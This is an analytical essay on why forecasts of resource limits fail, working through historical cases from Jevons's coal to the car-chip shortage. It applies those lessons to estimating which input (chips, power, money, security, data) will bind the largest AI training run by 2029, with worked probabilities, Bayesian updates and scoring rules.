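If a new law raised the probability of licensed access to 60% and lowered the probability of negotiated access to 25%, the public's chance of early use would fall from 43% to 37%. Evaluators' chance of publishing freely would rise from 43% to 52%.

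## Why forecasts of resource limits fail: cases from coal to car chips

A forecast of resource limits can fail in two ways. It can be a false alarm, naming a limit that doesn't bind by the given date, or it can miss a constraint, leaving out a limit that does bind. On the 2029 question, someone who answers "power" when the trend holds has raised a false alarm, and someone who answers "none" when chips turn out to be the limit has missed a constraint. Someone who answers "power" when the limit is chips has done both.

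False alarms about resource limits lead people to pay for capacity they don't need, while a missed limit can leave expensive equipment idle because a cheap part is unavailable. People have forecast resource limits since the 19th century, and in the older cases it is fairly clear which step of the reasoning failed.

### Jevons and British coal

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, asked how long British industry could keep growing on coal. Official records showed that output had been rising by about 3.5% a year, and had reached 83.6 million tons in 1861. At that rate it would reach 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. If a country uses C tons in the first year and its use grows at a yearly rate r, a stock of S tons lasts

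years = ln(1 + rS/C) ÷ ln(1 + r).

With Jevons's figures, this gives 104 years. Doubling the amount of coal would have added only 20 years, but at 1% growth the original amount would have lasted 240 years. The result therefore depended much more on the growth rate than on the amount of coal.

Jevons expected deeper mining to make coal so expensive that growth would stop long before the mines were empty. British output peaked in 1913 and then fell by about 2% a year, according to Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question*. He was right that coal output couldn't keep growing. According to the preface to the third edition of his book, two Royal Commissions wrongly treated his table as a prophecy, and when actual output diverged from the table, they dismissed his argument.

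Jevons was wrong in his larger claim that Britain's industrial growth would end with cheap coal. He had considered substitutes at length. A large windmill had the power of about seven horses, so the Dowlais ironworks would have needed 1,000 windmills, which would have stopped in calm weather. Water power was steady but available only in some places. He argued that petroleum could not replace coal because the special coals from which Britain made it would soon run out.

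Oil wells eventually supplied far more than those coals could. A 2012 blog post, also called *The Coal Question*, notes that oil helped world fossil fuel use grow at roughly Jevons's 3.5% a year until the 1970s. His growth rate therefore held up well for energy in general, but coal supplied a shrinking share of it.

Jevons's argument about efficiency has held up better. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold, because people found many new uses for cheaper iron. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

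### A wager on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would cost more in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The loser would pay the difference in price. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that time, but the metals got cheaper. Tin, for example, fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

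Ehrlich's forecast left little room for supply to respond. When a metal becomes expensive, mining companies look for more of it and manufacturers try to use less. These responses don't always keep prices down, although people often cite the bet as proof that they do. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, looked at the prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets by a wide margin. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* describes a 2024 analysis by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, which found that the winner changes from decade to decade.

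The decade they happened to choose therefore explains much of Simon's win. The bet also tested prices, which are only loosely related to limits. A metal can get more expensive for ten years without any manufacturer having to stop work for lack of it.

### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move 2 megabytes of data. RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed. A longer report by Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity in 1998, and Huber and Mills thought the digital economy could use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. According to *Exchanges*, the Greening Earth Society, which had funding from a coal industry group, sponsored the report.

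Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where they could. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut his estimate by a factor of eight, to about 1% of American electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001) calculated that all office equipment in the country, whether or not it was online, used about 71 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2% of American electricity. This broader count is a useful check because analysts knew the total number of computers much better than the number used for the internet.

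For a while, events seemed to support Huber and Mills. California came close to running out of power, and newspapers urged readers to turn off idle computers. But IEEE Spectrum's *Fueling the Internet* reports that most experts who looked into it blamed other causes. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That figure excludes home and office computers, but including them would still leave the share far below half.

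Mills still had defenders. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, asked whether he had been a prophet, but treated the dispute as being about whether electronic devices raise total electricity use. They could well do so without the internet using half of the grid's electricity.

Huber and Mills projected rapid growth in data without allowing enough for equipment to become more efficient. If their ratio of one pound of coal for every 2 megabytes had stayed the same, sending a 2-gigabyte film would take 1,000 pounds of coal.

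Other analysts repeated the mistake on a world scale, extrapolating from rising data traffic to conclude that data centres might have doubled their energy use since 2010, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). Eric Masanet's team instead counted the equipment and estimated how much energy it used. They found that energy use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while computing grew by 550% (Axios, *Study*, 2020). Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by about 20% a year.

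Much of the gain came from virtualisation, which lets one server do jobs that used to need several. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, 2020) found that the average server ran five times as many jobs as before. Doing 6.5 times as much computing therefore required only about 1.3 times as many servers.

Efficiency held energy use down in data centres but not coal use in Scottish ironworks. In both cases,

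growth in resource use = growth in output ÷ growth in efficiency.

The growth in resource use equals the growth in output divided by the gain in efficiency. For data centres this was 6.5 ÷ 6.1, or 1.06, and for the ironworks it was at least 30 ÷ 3, or 10. A forecaster has to estimate both output and efficiency, because better efficiency can also increase output by making it cheaper.

Masanet's team warned industry and government against complacency, according to Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*. The warning was justified, because the false alarms about data-centre electricity before 2020 were a poor guide to AI, whose power use in the United States has grown faster than even Epoch AI projected in 2024.

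### Hubbert's peak

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, predicted when American oil production would peak. Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, reasoned that a graph of yearly production must start at zero and end at zero. The area under the curve is all the oil the country will ever produce:

∫ P(t) dt = Q,

where P is production per year and Q is the total. He estimated that Q was 150 billion barrels and sketched a curve with that area, which peaked around 1965. Another 50 billion barrels delayed the peak only until about 1970.

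A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. A symmetrical production curve peaks when half the oil is gone, which is 75 billion barrels if the total is 150 billion. By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, and it was producing another 2.4 billion a year. At that rate it would reach 75 billion a little over nine years later, in 1965.

US oil production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, then declined for 38 years to 1.8 billion (Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023). Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock to let oil flow, and production passed the old record in 2018. It averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or 5 billion for the year (EIA, *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026*, 2026). By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion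 barrels, well above Hubbert's higher estimate of the total it would ever produce.

Hubbert's estimate failed because it covered only oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time. He listed another 1,000 billion barrels of shale oil separately, but this was in rock that has to be heated before it yields oil. Neither category included the oil in dense rock that companies later extracted by fracturing. His own paper described how new technology had already reversed a decline in Illinois, where oil production fell for about 25 years, then rose to a much higher peak in 1940 after explorers began using seismographs to find oil.

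Deming seems too harsh in concluding that Hubbert's theory never had any predictive value. The conclusion rests on Hubbert's admission that a production curve can have several peaks, but Hubbert also wrote, correctly, that better recovery methods were unlikely to change the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. His critics estimated the total amount of oil more accurately, but their forecasts for the following decades were worse. The US Geological Survey put the country's oil at up to 590 billion barrels and expected it to meet demand beyond the end of the century, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, but production fell by almost half.

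Hubbert's forecast was useful as long as no new extraction method could spread widely, and it should have included a date after which people shouldn't rely on it. His success also encouraged people to apply the idea too broadly. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter said that world oil production could probably rise for only another six to eight years. Production rose from 21.7 billion barrels that year to 34 billion in 2018.

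### The traffic that never came

In 1998 a US Department of Commerce report claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The report's source for this figure was a phone interview, according to the blog post *Words Matter* (2003). Commerce officials repeated the figure in many speeches, and telecoms companies kept laying cable to meet the expected demand.

Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found that internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year, despite claims that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5-fold a year. A company that believed those claims would have prepared for traffic to grow about 2,000-fold in three years, when it actually grew eightfold.

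In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko traced another version of the claim to UUNET, which ran one of the largest networks. UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, and others took this as a measure of everyone's traffic. At the end of 2000, UUNET's Mike O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Three years at those rates would leave 64 times as much capacity per unit of traffic. If construction then stopped, traffic would take six years to catch up.

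The feared shortage of network capacity was therefore a false alarm, caused by overestimates of demand. Other limits got less attention. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the main obstacles to be the "last mile" between the network and each customer, and the work of setting up new services.

### Cheap chips that stopped car factories

Manufacturers failed to forecast the car-chip shortage of 2020–22. By keeping only a small stock of chips, they had implicitly assumed that more would always arrive in time. A U.S. Department of Commerce survey in late 2021, which received more than 150 responses, found that the typical buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5, while demand had risen by up to 17%. Carmakers were among the worst affected, according to *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (Leonhardt, 2022).

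A moderate gap between supply and demand can quickly use up a stock of this size. If buyers needed 17% more chips than in 2019 and supply stayed the same, they would draw down 0.17 days' worth of chips every day. A 40-day stock would run out in 235 days. Supply grew somewhat, so the stock probably declined more slowly than this.

The scarce parts were mostly simple ones that factories made with older equipment. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* (2022) lists microcontrollers (small processors that each control one device), analog chips, and optical components. Someone who tracked the world's total chip production, or its most advanced factories, could well have overlooked these parts. A factory that makes phone processors can't easily switch to making the microcontroller for a car's brakes, and most chip factories were already running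 at 90% of capacity or more, as IndustryWeek reports.

The price of these parts was a poor guide to their importance. Suppose a $30,000 car can't leave the factory without a $5 chip. The carmaker would pay $500 for it, but when chip factories are already at full capacity, a higher price mostly determines who gets the existing chips. In the terms used earlier for plant nutrients, the elasticity of substitution between the chip and the rest of the car is zero.

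### Signs that a forecast is about to fail

These cases suggest seven ways a forecast can go wrong. A forecaster can check for signs of most of them before the outcome is known.

| What goes wrong | Example | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast ignores the supply response | Metals wager | Whether supply growth comes from current plans, although suppliers could expand before the target date |
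| It ignores substitution and efficiency | Coal, internet electricity | Whether it holds the resource needed per unit of output fixed, although that amount has been falling |
| Its categories are too coarse | Car chips, American oil | Whether one total combines things that can't replace each other, or depends on today's methods |
| It misjudges demand | Internet traffic | Whether anyone has measured the claimed growth, and whether they measured use or capacity |
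| It takes announcements as capacity | Grid queues | How many projects have paid deposits, ordered equipment or found a tenant |
| The output that matters changes | Coal and energy | Whether the newest products improve without using more of the resource |
| The warning causes its own correction | Fibre-optic cable | Whether people with money believe the warning and have time to act on it |

A forecast can stay accurate after the quantity it measures stops mattering for the original reason, which makes the change easy to miss. Even a perfect forecast of British coal production would have been little help in estimating how much energy Britain could use in 1960. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down why the measured quantity matters and checking every year whether that reason still holds.

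Warnings that prompt people to fix the problem are the hardest to judge afterwards. In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce used its survey to argue for $52 billion of spending on American chip production. If new factories prevent a later shortage, a forecaster who predicted one will look wrong, even if the warning persuaded people to build them. The response can also go too far, as it did with fibre. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by making two forecasts, one of what would happen if investment stayed as planned and one of what they expect to happen. Jevons tried something similar by calling his calculation hypothetical, but many readers ignored this.

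### The same failures in AI forecasts

Several of the AI forecasts described earlier have the same weaknesses. Many of their target dates have not yet passed, so some of these judgements could change.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out around 2024 (2022) | False alarm; the date moved to 2028 | Definition of usable text too narrow, better methods ignored |
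| Power is the tightest of four limits up to 2030 (Epoch AI, 2024) | Open, but AI power capacity grew faster than projected | Supply growth taken from existing plans |
| The same four limits, without security | Missed constraint | List covered supplies but not developers' own safety rules |
| Too much HBM in 2025 (Morgan Stanley, 2024) | Missed constraint | Demand misjudged |
| HBM limits chip production (Epoch AI, 2024) | Right, but the shortage spread to ordinary memory | Category too narrow, since both come from the same factories |
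| "Peak data" ends pre-training as researchers knew it (Sutskever, 2024) | Partly right; models kept improving through reinforcement learning | The output that mattered changed |
| Data centres need most of the power requested in Texas | Open, but very unlikely | Announcements taken as capacity |
| The United States needs at least 50 GW for AI by 2028 (Anthropic, 2025) | Open | The warning could bring about faster permits |
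| A shortage of computing power is near (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) | Open; rents rose for months, then some fell in November | Growth in tokens is a poor measure of demand |

In 2024, a reader could have spotted the weakness in the power forecast, because the study gave the source of its growth rate. Morgan Stanley's mistake was harder to detect, because past memory gluts seemed to support the same conclusion as the false alarms.

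Finding a mechanism is also easy once the result is known. A list of seven mechanisms can explain almost any failure, so it is useful only to forecasters who apply it before they know the outcome. They could, for example, write next to each forecast which of the seven is most likely to make it wrong.

The car-chip case suggests that the constraints AI forecasts have missed are most likely to be parts that cost little, come from few suppliers, have no quick substitute and are scarce in buyers' warehouses. The insulating film in chip substrates fits at least the first two descriptions, since it costs little and Ajinomoto makes nearly all of it. A forecast for "chips" should therefore include this film, though that doesn't mean it will run short in 2029.

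### Shortages that last for years

A shortage can last for decades before people find a way around it, so these cases don't justify betting against every predicted shortage. American oil production declined for 38 years before it recovered, and the fracking boom of the 2010s came too late to help a company that needed the oil in 1990.

AI also differs from coal in how fast demand grows. Suppose demand grows by a factor g each year, suppliers planned for growth of w, and new capacity takes L years to build. Just before the new capacity arrives, the share of demand that suppliers can't meet at the old price is

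unmet share = 1 − (w/g)^L.

| Example | Demand growth per year | Planned supply growth per year | Lead time | Unmet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, with no new mines | 3.5% | none | 5 years | 16% |
| AI chips, short lead time | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2 years | 36% |
| AI chips, long lead time | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 4 years | 59% |

The lead times and the planned twofold growth are illustrative. In this comparison, a coal industry that stopped expanding for five years would leave a smaller share of demand unmet than AI suppliers who doubled output every year when customers wanted 2.5 times as much. In practice, the shortage would appear partly as higher prices, which would rise until some customers gave up.

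Long lead times can also lead suppliers to build too much. Telecoms companies also had fast growth and slow construction, and they ended up with a glut because demand grew more slowly than they believed. If demand for AI only doubled each year while suppliers prepared for 2.5-fold annual growth, after four years they would have 2.4 times the capacity they needed.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people retell famous warnings that failed more often than correct forecasts that helped a company order its equipment on time. Six or seven well-known cases can illustrate the ways forecasts fail, but we can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

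These cases support the earlier advice to compare a forecast's horizon with the lead time. Jevons was forecasting a century ahead, which left time for a new fuel. Carmakers ran out of chips within two years, before anyone could build many new factories.

By the same reasoning, a packaging shortage in late 2026 is weak evidence of one at the end of 2029, while a shortage of large gas turbines in late 2026 is strong evidence of a turbine shortage at the end of 2029. New chip factories could open just before or just after that date, so forecasters have to find out which ones companies have already started building.

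## Assigning probabilities, updating them and scoring the result

To answer the 2029 question, a forecaster can first estimate the chance that the largest training run reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The answer would then be "none", and the forecaster can divide the remaining probability among the other seven answers. The probabilities below are illustrative and use evidence up to late 2026, so readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the arithmetic.

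### The chance that the trend holds

A training run of 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy 20 million H100-equivalents for six months if the chips ran at 40% of full speed. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its fleet triples every year, it will have about 80 million by mid-2029, and the run would need a quarter of them. If the fleet only doubles every year, OpenAI will have 19 million, which is slightly too few even if it stops all other work.

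Training runs may already be behind the trend. The speculative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the biggest models of 2026 is about a third of what fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would give by the end of that year. From that level, runs would have to grow almost sixfold a year to reach the threshold.

Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may not be very informative for decision-makers when growth is exponential, so it is better to forecast the probability of crossing a threshold than to forecast a single size. A reasonable probability for the outcome "none" is 25%.

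"No single input" gets 10%, because companies spend most on whatever is scarcest, which tends to even out shortages. The six causes share the remaining 65%.

### Dividing up the other 65%

A forecaster could start with the shares in this table, which apply only if the judges name one cause. The evidence supports changing four of those shares.

| Answer | Starting share | Revised share | Final probability |
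|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| Power and powered buildings | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| Money | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Security or policy | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Data | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Something not on the list | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| No single input | | | 10% |
| None | | | 25% |

A six-month run has to start by mid-2029, about two and a half years from late 2026. Some supplies, including memory factories, large gas turbines and most grid connections, take longer than that to expand, so the forecaster should count what companies are already building or have on order. Suppliers of packaging, buildings and small turbines still have time to expand, so their prices and plans matter more than their present capacity.

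Chips get the largest share of the probability partly because the question's rules count chips kept for customers as a chip shortage if the developer was trying to buy more. Nearly all leading developers say they want more. The share falls slightly because memory makers now have the profits and orders to expand before 2029.

For power, the 2024 method implies that a run at the threshold needs about 7 GW. OpenAI's Stargate programme is supposed to have more than 9 GW in 2029. If two-thirds of that is ready and half of the ready capacity goes to one run, the run gets about 3 GW, and OpenAI would have to find the other 4 GW or so at other sites. Small turbines would be ready in time, but most new grid connections would come too late.

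A simulation gives power a higher probability than this. If Epoch AI's 2024 ranges for chips and for power across several sites are treated as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, power has the lower ceiling 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 77%, because ceilings that rise and fall together swap order less often. American AI capacity has since grown faster than the study projected, and doubling the power ceiling to reflect this lowers the figure to 63%. The simulation still favours power, while what cloud companies told TSMC favours chips, and neither is strong enough evidence to justify a wide gap between the two probabilities.

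The 25% for "none" is a direct judgement, not the result of multiplying separate probabilities for chips, power and money. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected to multiplying probabilities in this way because the steps tend to succeed together.

The share for money depends on who trains the largest model. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a 30% chance of doing so, Google has 25%, and all others together have 15%. If money would be the cause in 5% of cases for Anthropic, 30% for OpenAI, 5% for Google and 20% for the others, its overall share is

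0.30 × 5% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 15%.

The question covers only the developer that trains the largest model, and OpenAI will probably not be that developer if it runs out of money. This is why OpenAI's 30% is not higher, despite the company's large losses.

The probability for security rises to 15% because two leading developers halted training work several times in 2026. Models in 2029 will probably be more dangerous, and new laws could add waiting periods. A higher probability would be hard to justify because most of the halts lasted only weeks. The probability for data stays at 5% because a developer short of text can still use all its computing power by training a larger model.

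The last share should come from the record of missed constraints. Since Epoch AI published its list of four constraints in August 2024, memory, powered buildings and security have held back frontier developers. The list covered the first two but not security, so it missed one out of three. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one to the misses and two to the cases, which gives 2/5, or 40%. Most surprises would still fall under an existing heading. For example, a shortage of insulating film would count as chips, and a shortage of transformers as power. If a quarter of surprises don't fit a heading, the share is a quarter of 40%, or 10%. Three cases are very few, but they make the original 5% look too low.

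### What panels and platforms have forecast

No public platform seems to have asked which input will limit the largest run, but several have asked about individual inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). FRI also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests.

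In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public what share of US electricity would go to training and running AI systems. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 7.4%, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Good Judgment Open's *How much net electricity will the US generate in 2026* puts recent US generation at 4,304 terawatt-hours a year. At that level, the median forecast amounts to about 318 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 36 GW.

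For the 2029 question, suppose AI's electricity use grows by half in 2030. The panel's median then implies 24 GW at the end of 2029. If one run could get 26% of that, the share Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it would have about 6 GW, compared with the 7 GW it needs. Capacity is somewhat higher than average use, so it is unclear from the median whether the run would have enough power.

Estimates for all data centres offer a check on the 7.4%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use about 11.8% of American power by 2030, up from 4.5% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). EPRI puts AI's present share of data-centre electricity at 15–25%, so both forecasts can be right only if AI accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the growth. That is plausible but leaves little room for other computing to expand. EPRI's own range for all data centres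 is 9–17%, and its estimates have risen by about 60% in two years (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

LEAP also asked for forecasts of world capacity in hyperscale data centres (at least 100 MW) at the end of 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast is 92 GW among experts, 86 GW among superforecasters and 83 GW among the public. Capacity was 36 GW in 2024, so the experts' median implies growth of about 17% a year. Deloitte's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook* gives 92 GW as the additional power that AI data centres are expected to need by 2027. The two figures can't both accurately predict what companies will build. Deloitte's is an estimate of need, and Deloitte warns that the grid may not meet that need.

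The experts expected private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, growth of only 12% a year, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

### How such forecasts have turned out

The 169 participants in FRI's 2022 tournament forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. Some participants argued that a lack of data would lead to smaller models, and others that funding might no longer be easy to get. Both medians were probably too low, since Llama 3.1's training alone would cost about $76 million at the H100 rental price of October 2026.

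Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public questions, has mixed results. For one year in *Most expensive AI training run by year*, the median forecast was $128 million and the answer was $178 million. For one date in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the median forecast was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the answer was 13,500. Both answers fell within the middle half of the forecasts.

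| Forecast | Median or central figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest AI experiment by end of 2024, superforecasters | $35 million | probably over $76 million |
| The same, experts | $60 million | probably over $76 million |
| Most expensive training run, Metaculus | $128 million | $178 million |
| Largest training run, Metaculus | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Grid power for US data centres at end of 2025, S&P Global | 58 GW | 64.4 GW |

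The last forecast dates from June 2025, so it was 10% too low after only half a year, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives more general evidence, from the 38 tournament questions that the institute has been able to score. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extrapolation either. Participants underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimated how fast companies would build new physical equipment. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. A panel could therefore underestimate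 demand for AI and overestimate how fast companies will build the power stations to supply it.

Panels can also fall behind events. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, LEAP's experts expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. In the same survey, LEAP asked what would enable or block human-level AI by 2040, which seems to be the closest it has come to asking about the binding constraint.

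The wording of a question can distort the result. One LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios, and FRI presented the answers as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario may be very sure or very unsure of that figure, and FRI then corrected its description. Questions can also end without an answer. Metaculus (2024) annulled a question with a 90% community forecast about a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

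Market prices react the fastest. If a chip rents for $3 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.50 on a two-year contract, the second year costs $2 an hour, ignoring interest, which suggests that traders expect rental prices to fall sharply. But newer chips could cause that fall as easily as a glut could, and few contracts extend to 2029, so market prices are most useful for forecasting the next year or two.

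The best starting point for forecasting the quantity of each input is its trend, adjusted for known lead times and compared with a panel's median forecast. A simulation can then combine the inputs, but someone still has to judge what it leaves out.

### Signs to watch

Evidence should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one answer than another. S&P Global (2026) asks whether cloud companies' capital expenditure will keep exceeding expectations. Since analysts' forecasts have repeatedly been too low, another year of higher spending would be weak evidence against a shortage of money, while a cut would be much more informative.

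The table shows each sign's effect on the odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Chips have a final probability of 20%, so their odds are 0.25. Doubling the odds to 0.5 raises the probability to 33%.

| Sign | How far ahead it speaks | How much to move the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers cut their investment plans | 2–3 years | double the odds of chips |
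| Memory prices and stocks return to normal | up to a year | more than halve the odds of chips in late 2028, but barely change them before 2028 |
| Makers of large turbines offer delivery before mid-2029 | 2–3 years | cut the odds of power by a quarter |
| Satellite images show developers' sites far behind schedule | 1–2 years | double the odds of power |
| Utilities raise their demand forecasts | up to 5 years | hardly at all |
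| A leading developer gives up computing capacity for lack of funds | about a year | double the odds of money |
| A law requires long waits between large training runs | several years | double the odds of security |
| A developer pauses for two weeks | weeks | hardly at all before mid-2029 |
| Prices of similar training tasks rise several-fold | about a year | double the odds of data, to about 6% |
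| No run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 | 2 years | halve the odds of "none" |
| Chip rents jump for a week | none | not at all |

Utilities' forecasts get little weight because they include projects that developers may never build. Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers* reports that a five-year forecast of growth in American peak demand includes about 90 GW for data centres, while lower industry estimates are 60–65 GW. Spending is better evidence, and American utilities raised their five-year spending plans by 20% in a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

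The size of the largest training run is the most direct sign, if anyone can measure it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* resolves "yes" if a developer uses at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Resolution relies first on developers' own statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, then on other experts. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. A "no" would mean that runs were about 17 months behind that trend, and the chance of "none" should then fall to a few per cent.

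### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should change each probability:

new probability of an answer = old probability × chance of the evidence if that answer is right ÷ overall chance of the evidence.

Suppose that in December 2028 memory prices have fallen by half and buyers again hold ten weeks' supply. A forecaster could give this outcome a 20% chance if chips and memory were going to be the limit in 2029, and a 70% chance if money were, because buyers who run out of funds stop ordering memory. The forecaster could assume 50% for every other answer.

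| Answer | Old probability | Chance of the evidence | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 9% |
| Power and powered buildings | 16% | 50% | 8.0% | 17% |
| Money | 10% | 70% | 7.0% | 15% |
| Security or policy | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Data | 3% | 50% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Something not on the list | 6% | 50% | 3.0% | 7% |
| No single input | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 11% |
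| None | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 27% |

The products add up to 46%, which is the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing each product by this total gives the new probabilities. The probability for chips falls from 20% to 9%, while the probability for power rises slightly even though the evidence is not about power.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If SK Hynix reported lower profits a month later, that would largely result from the lower prices. Someone who treated it as fresh evidence of equal strength would cut the probability for chips to 3%. Most updates should also be smaller than the one in this example. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts regularly, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) its dates for advanced AI moved only slightly, although its model had changed a good deal.

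### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score adds up the squared errors across all the answers:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …,

where p is the probability of each answer, and o is 1 for the answer that proves right and 0 for the rest. The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer. Lower is better for both.

For brevity, the table shows scores only for the shares of the six causes. If chips turn out to be the binding constraint, the starting forecast has a Brier score of 0.65² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.55, and a log score of −ln 0.35, or 1.05.

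| What binds | Starting shares: Brier, log | Revised shares: Brier, log | Equal shares: Brier, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | 0.55, 1.05 | 0.61, 1.20 | 0.83, 1.79 |
| Power | 0.65, 1.20 | 0.71, 1.39 | 0.83, 1.79 |
| Money | 0.95, 1.90 | 0.91, 1.90 | 0.83, 1.79 |
| Security or policy | 1.05, 2.30 | 0.91, 1.90 | 0.83, 1.79 |
| Data | 1.15, 3.00 | 1.11, 3.00 | 0.83, 1.79 |
| Something not on the list | 1.15, 3.00 | 1.01, 2.30 | 0.83, 1.79 |

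Both forecasts score better than a forecast that gives every constraint the same probability only if chips or power turns out to be the limiting constraint. The revised forecast scores slightly worse than the original in those two cases, but it improves on the original by a larger margin if the limit is security or something unexpected.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by publishing the probabilities they believe. Publishing different ones raises the expected Brier score by the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. Someone who believes in 35% for chips and 30% for power but publishes 45% and 20% should expect a Brier score 0.02 worse. The rules differ most when a forecaster gives a probability of zero to the answer that proves right, because the log score is then infinite, while the Brier score can never exceed 2. The log score therefore gives forecasters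 a strong reason to reserve some probability for causes not on the list.

One result is weak evidence of skill. If the starting shares were exactly right, their average Brier score would be 0.75, only slightly better than the 0.83 for equal shares, and they would do worse than equal shares 35% of the time. Metaculus used log scores to compare ten professional forecasters with the best automated forecaster on 96 questions. The professionals did better, but even with that many questions, a gap of that size could have arisen by chance about 8% of the time.

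A forecaster who wants to know before 2030 whether the method works should therefore also answer smaller questions every year. These could cover the size of the largest run, the power of the largest campus, memory makers' investment and the total length of security pauses. Ten questions a year would give 30 scores by the end of 2029. They would carry less information than 30 independent scores, though, because a single event, such as a fall in AI investment, could decide several questions at once.
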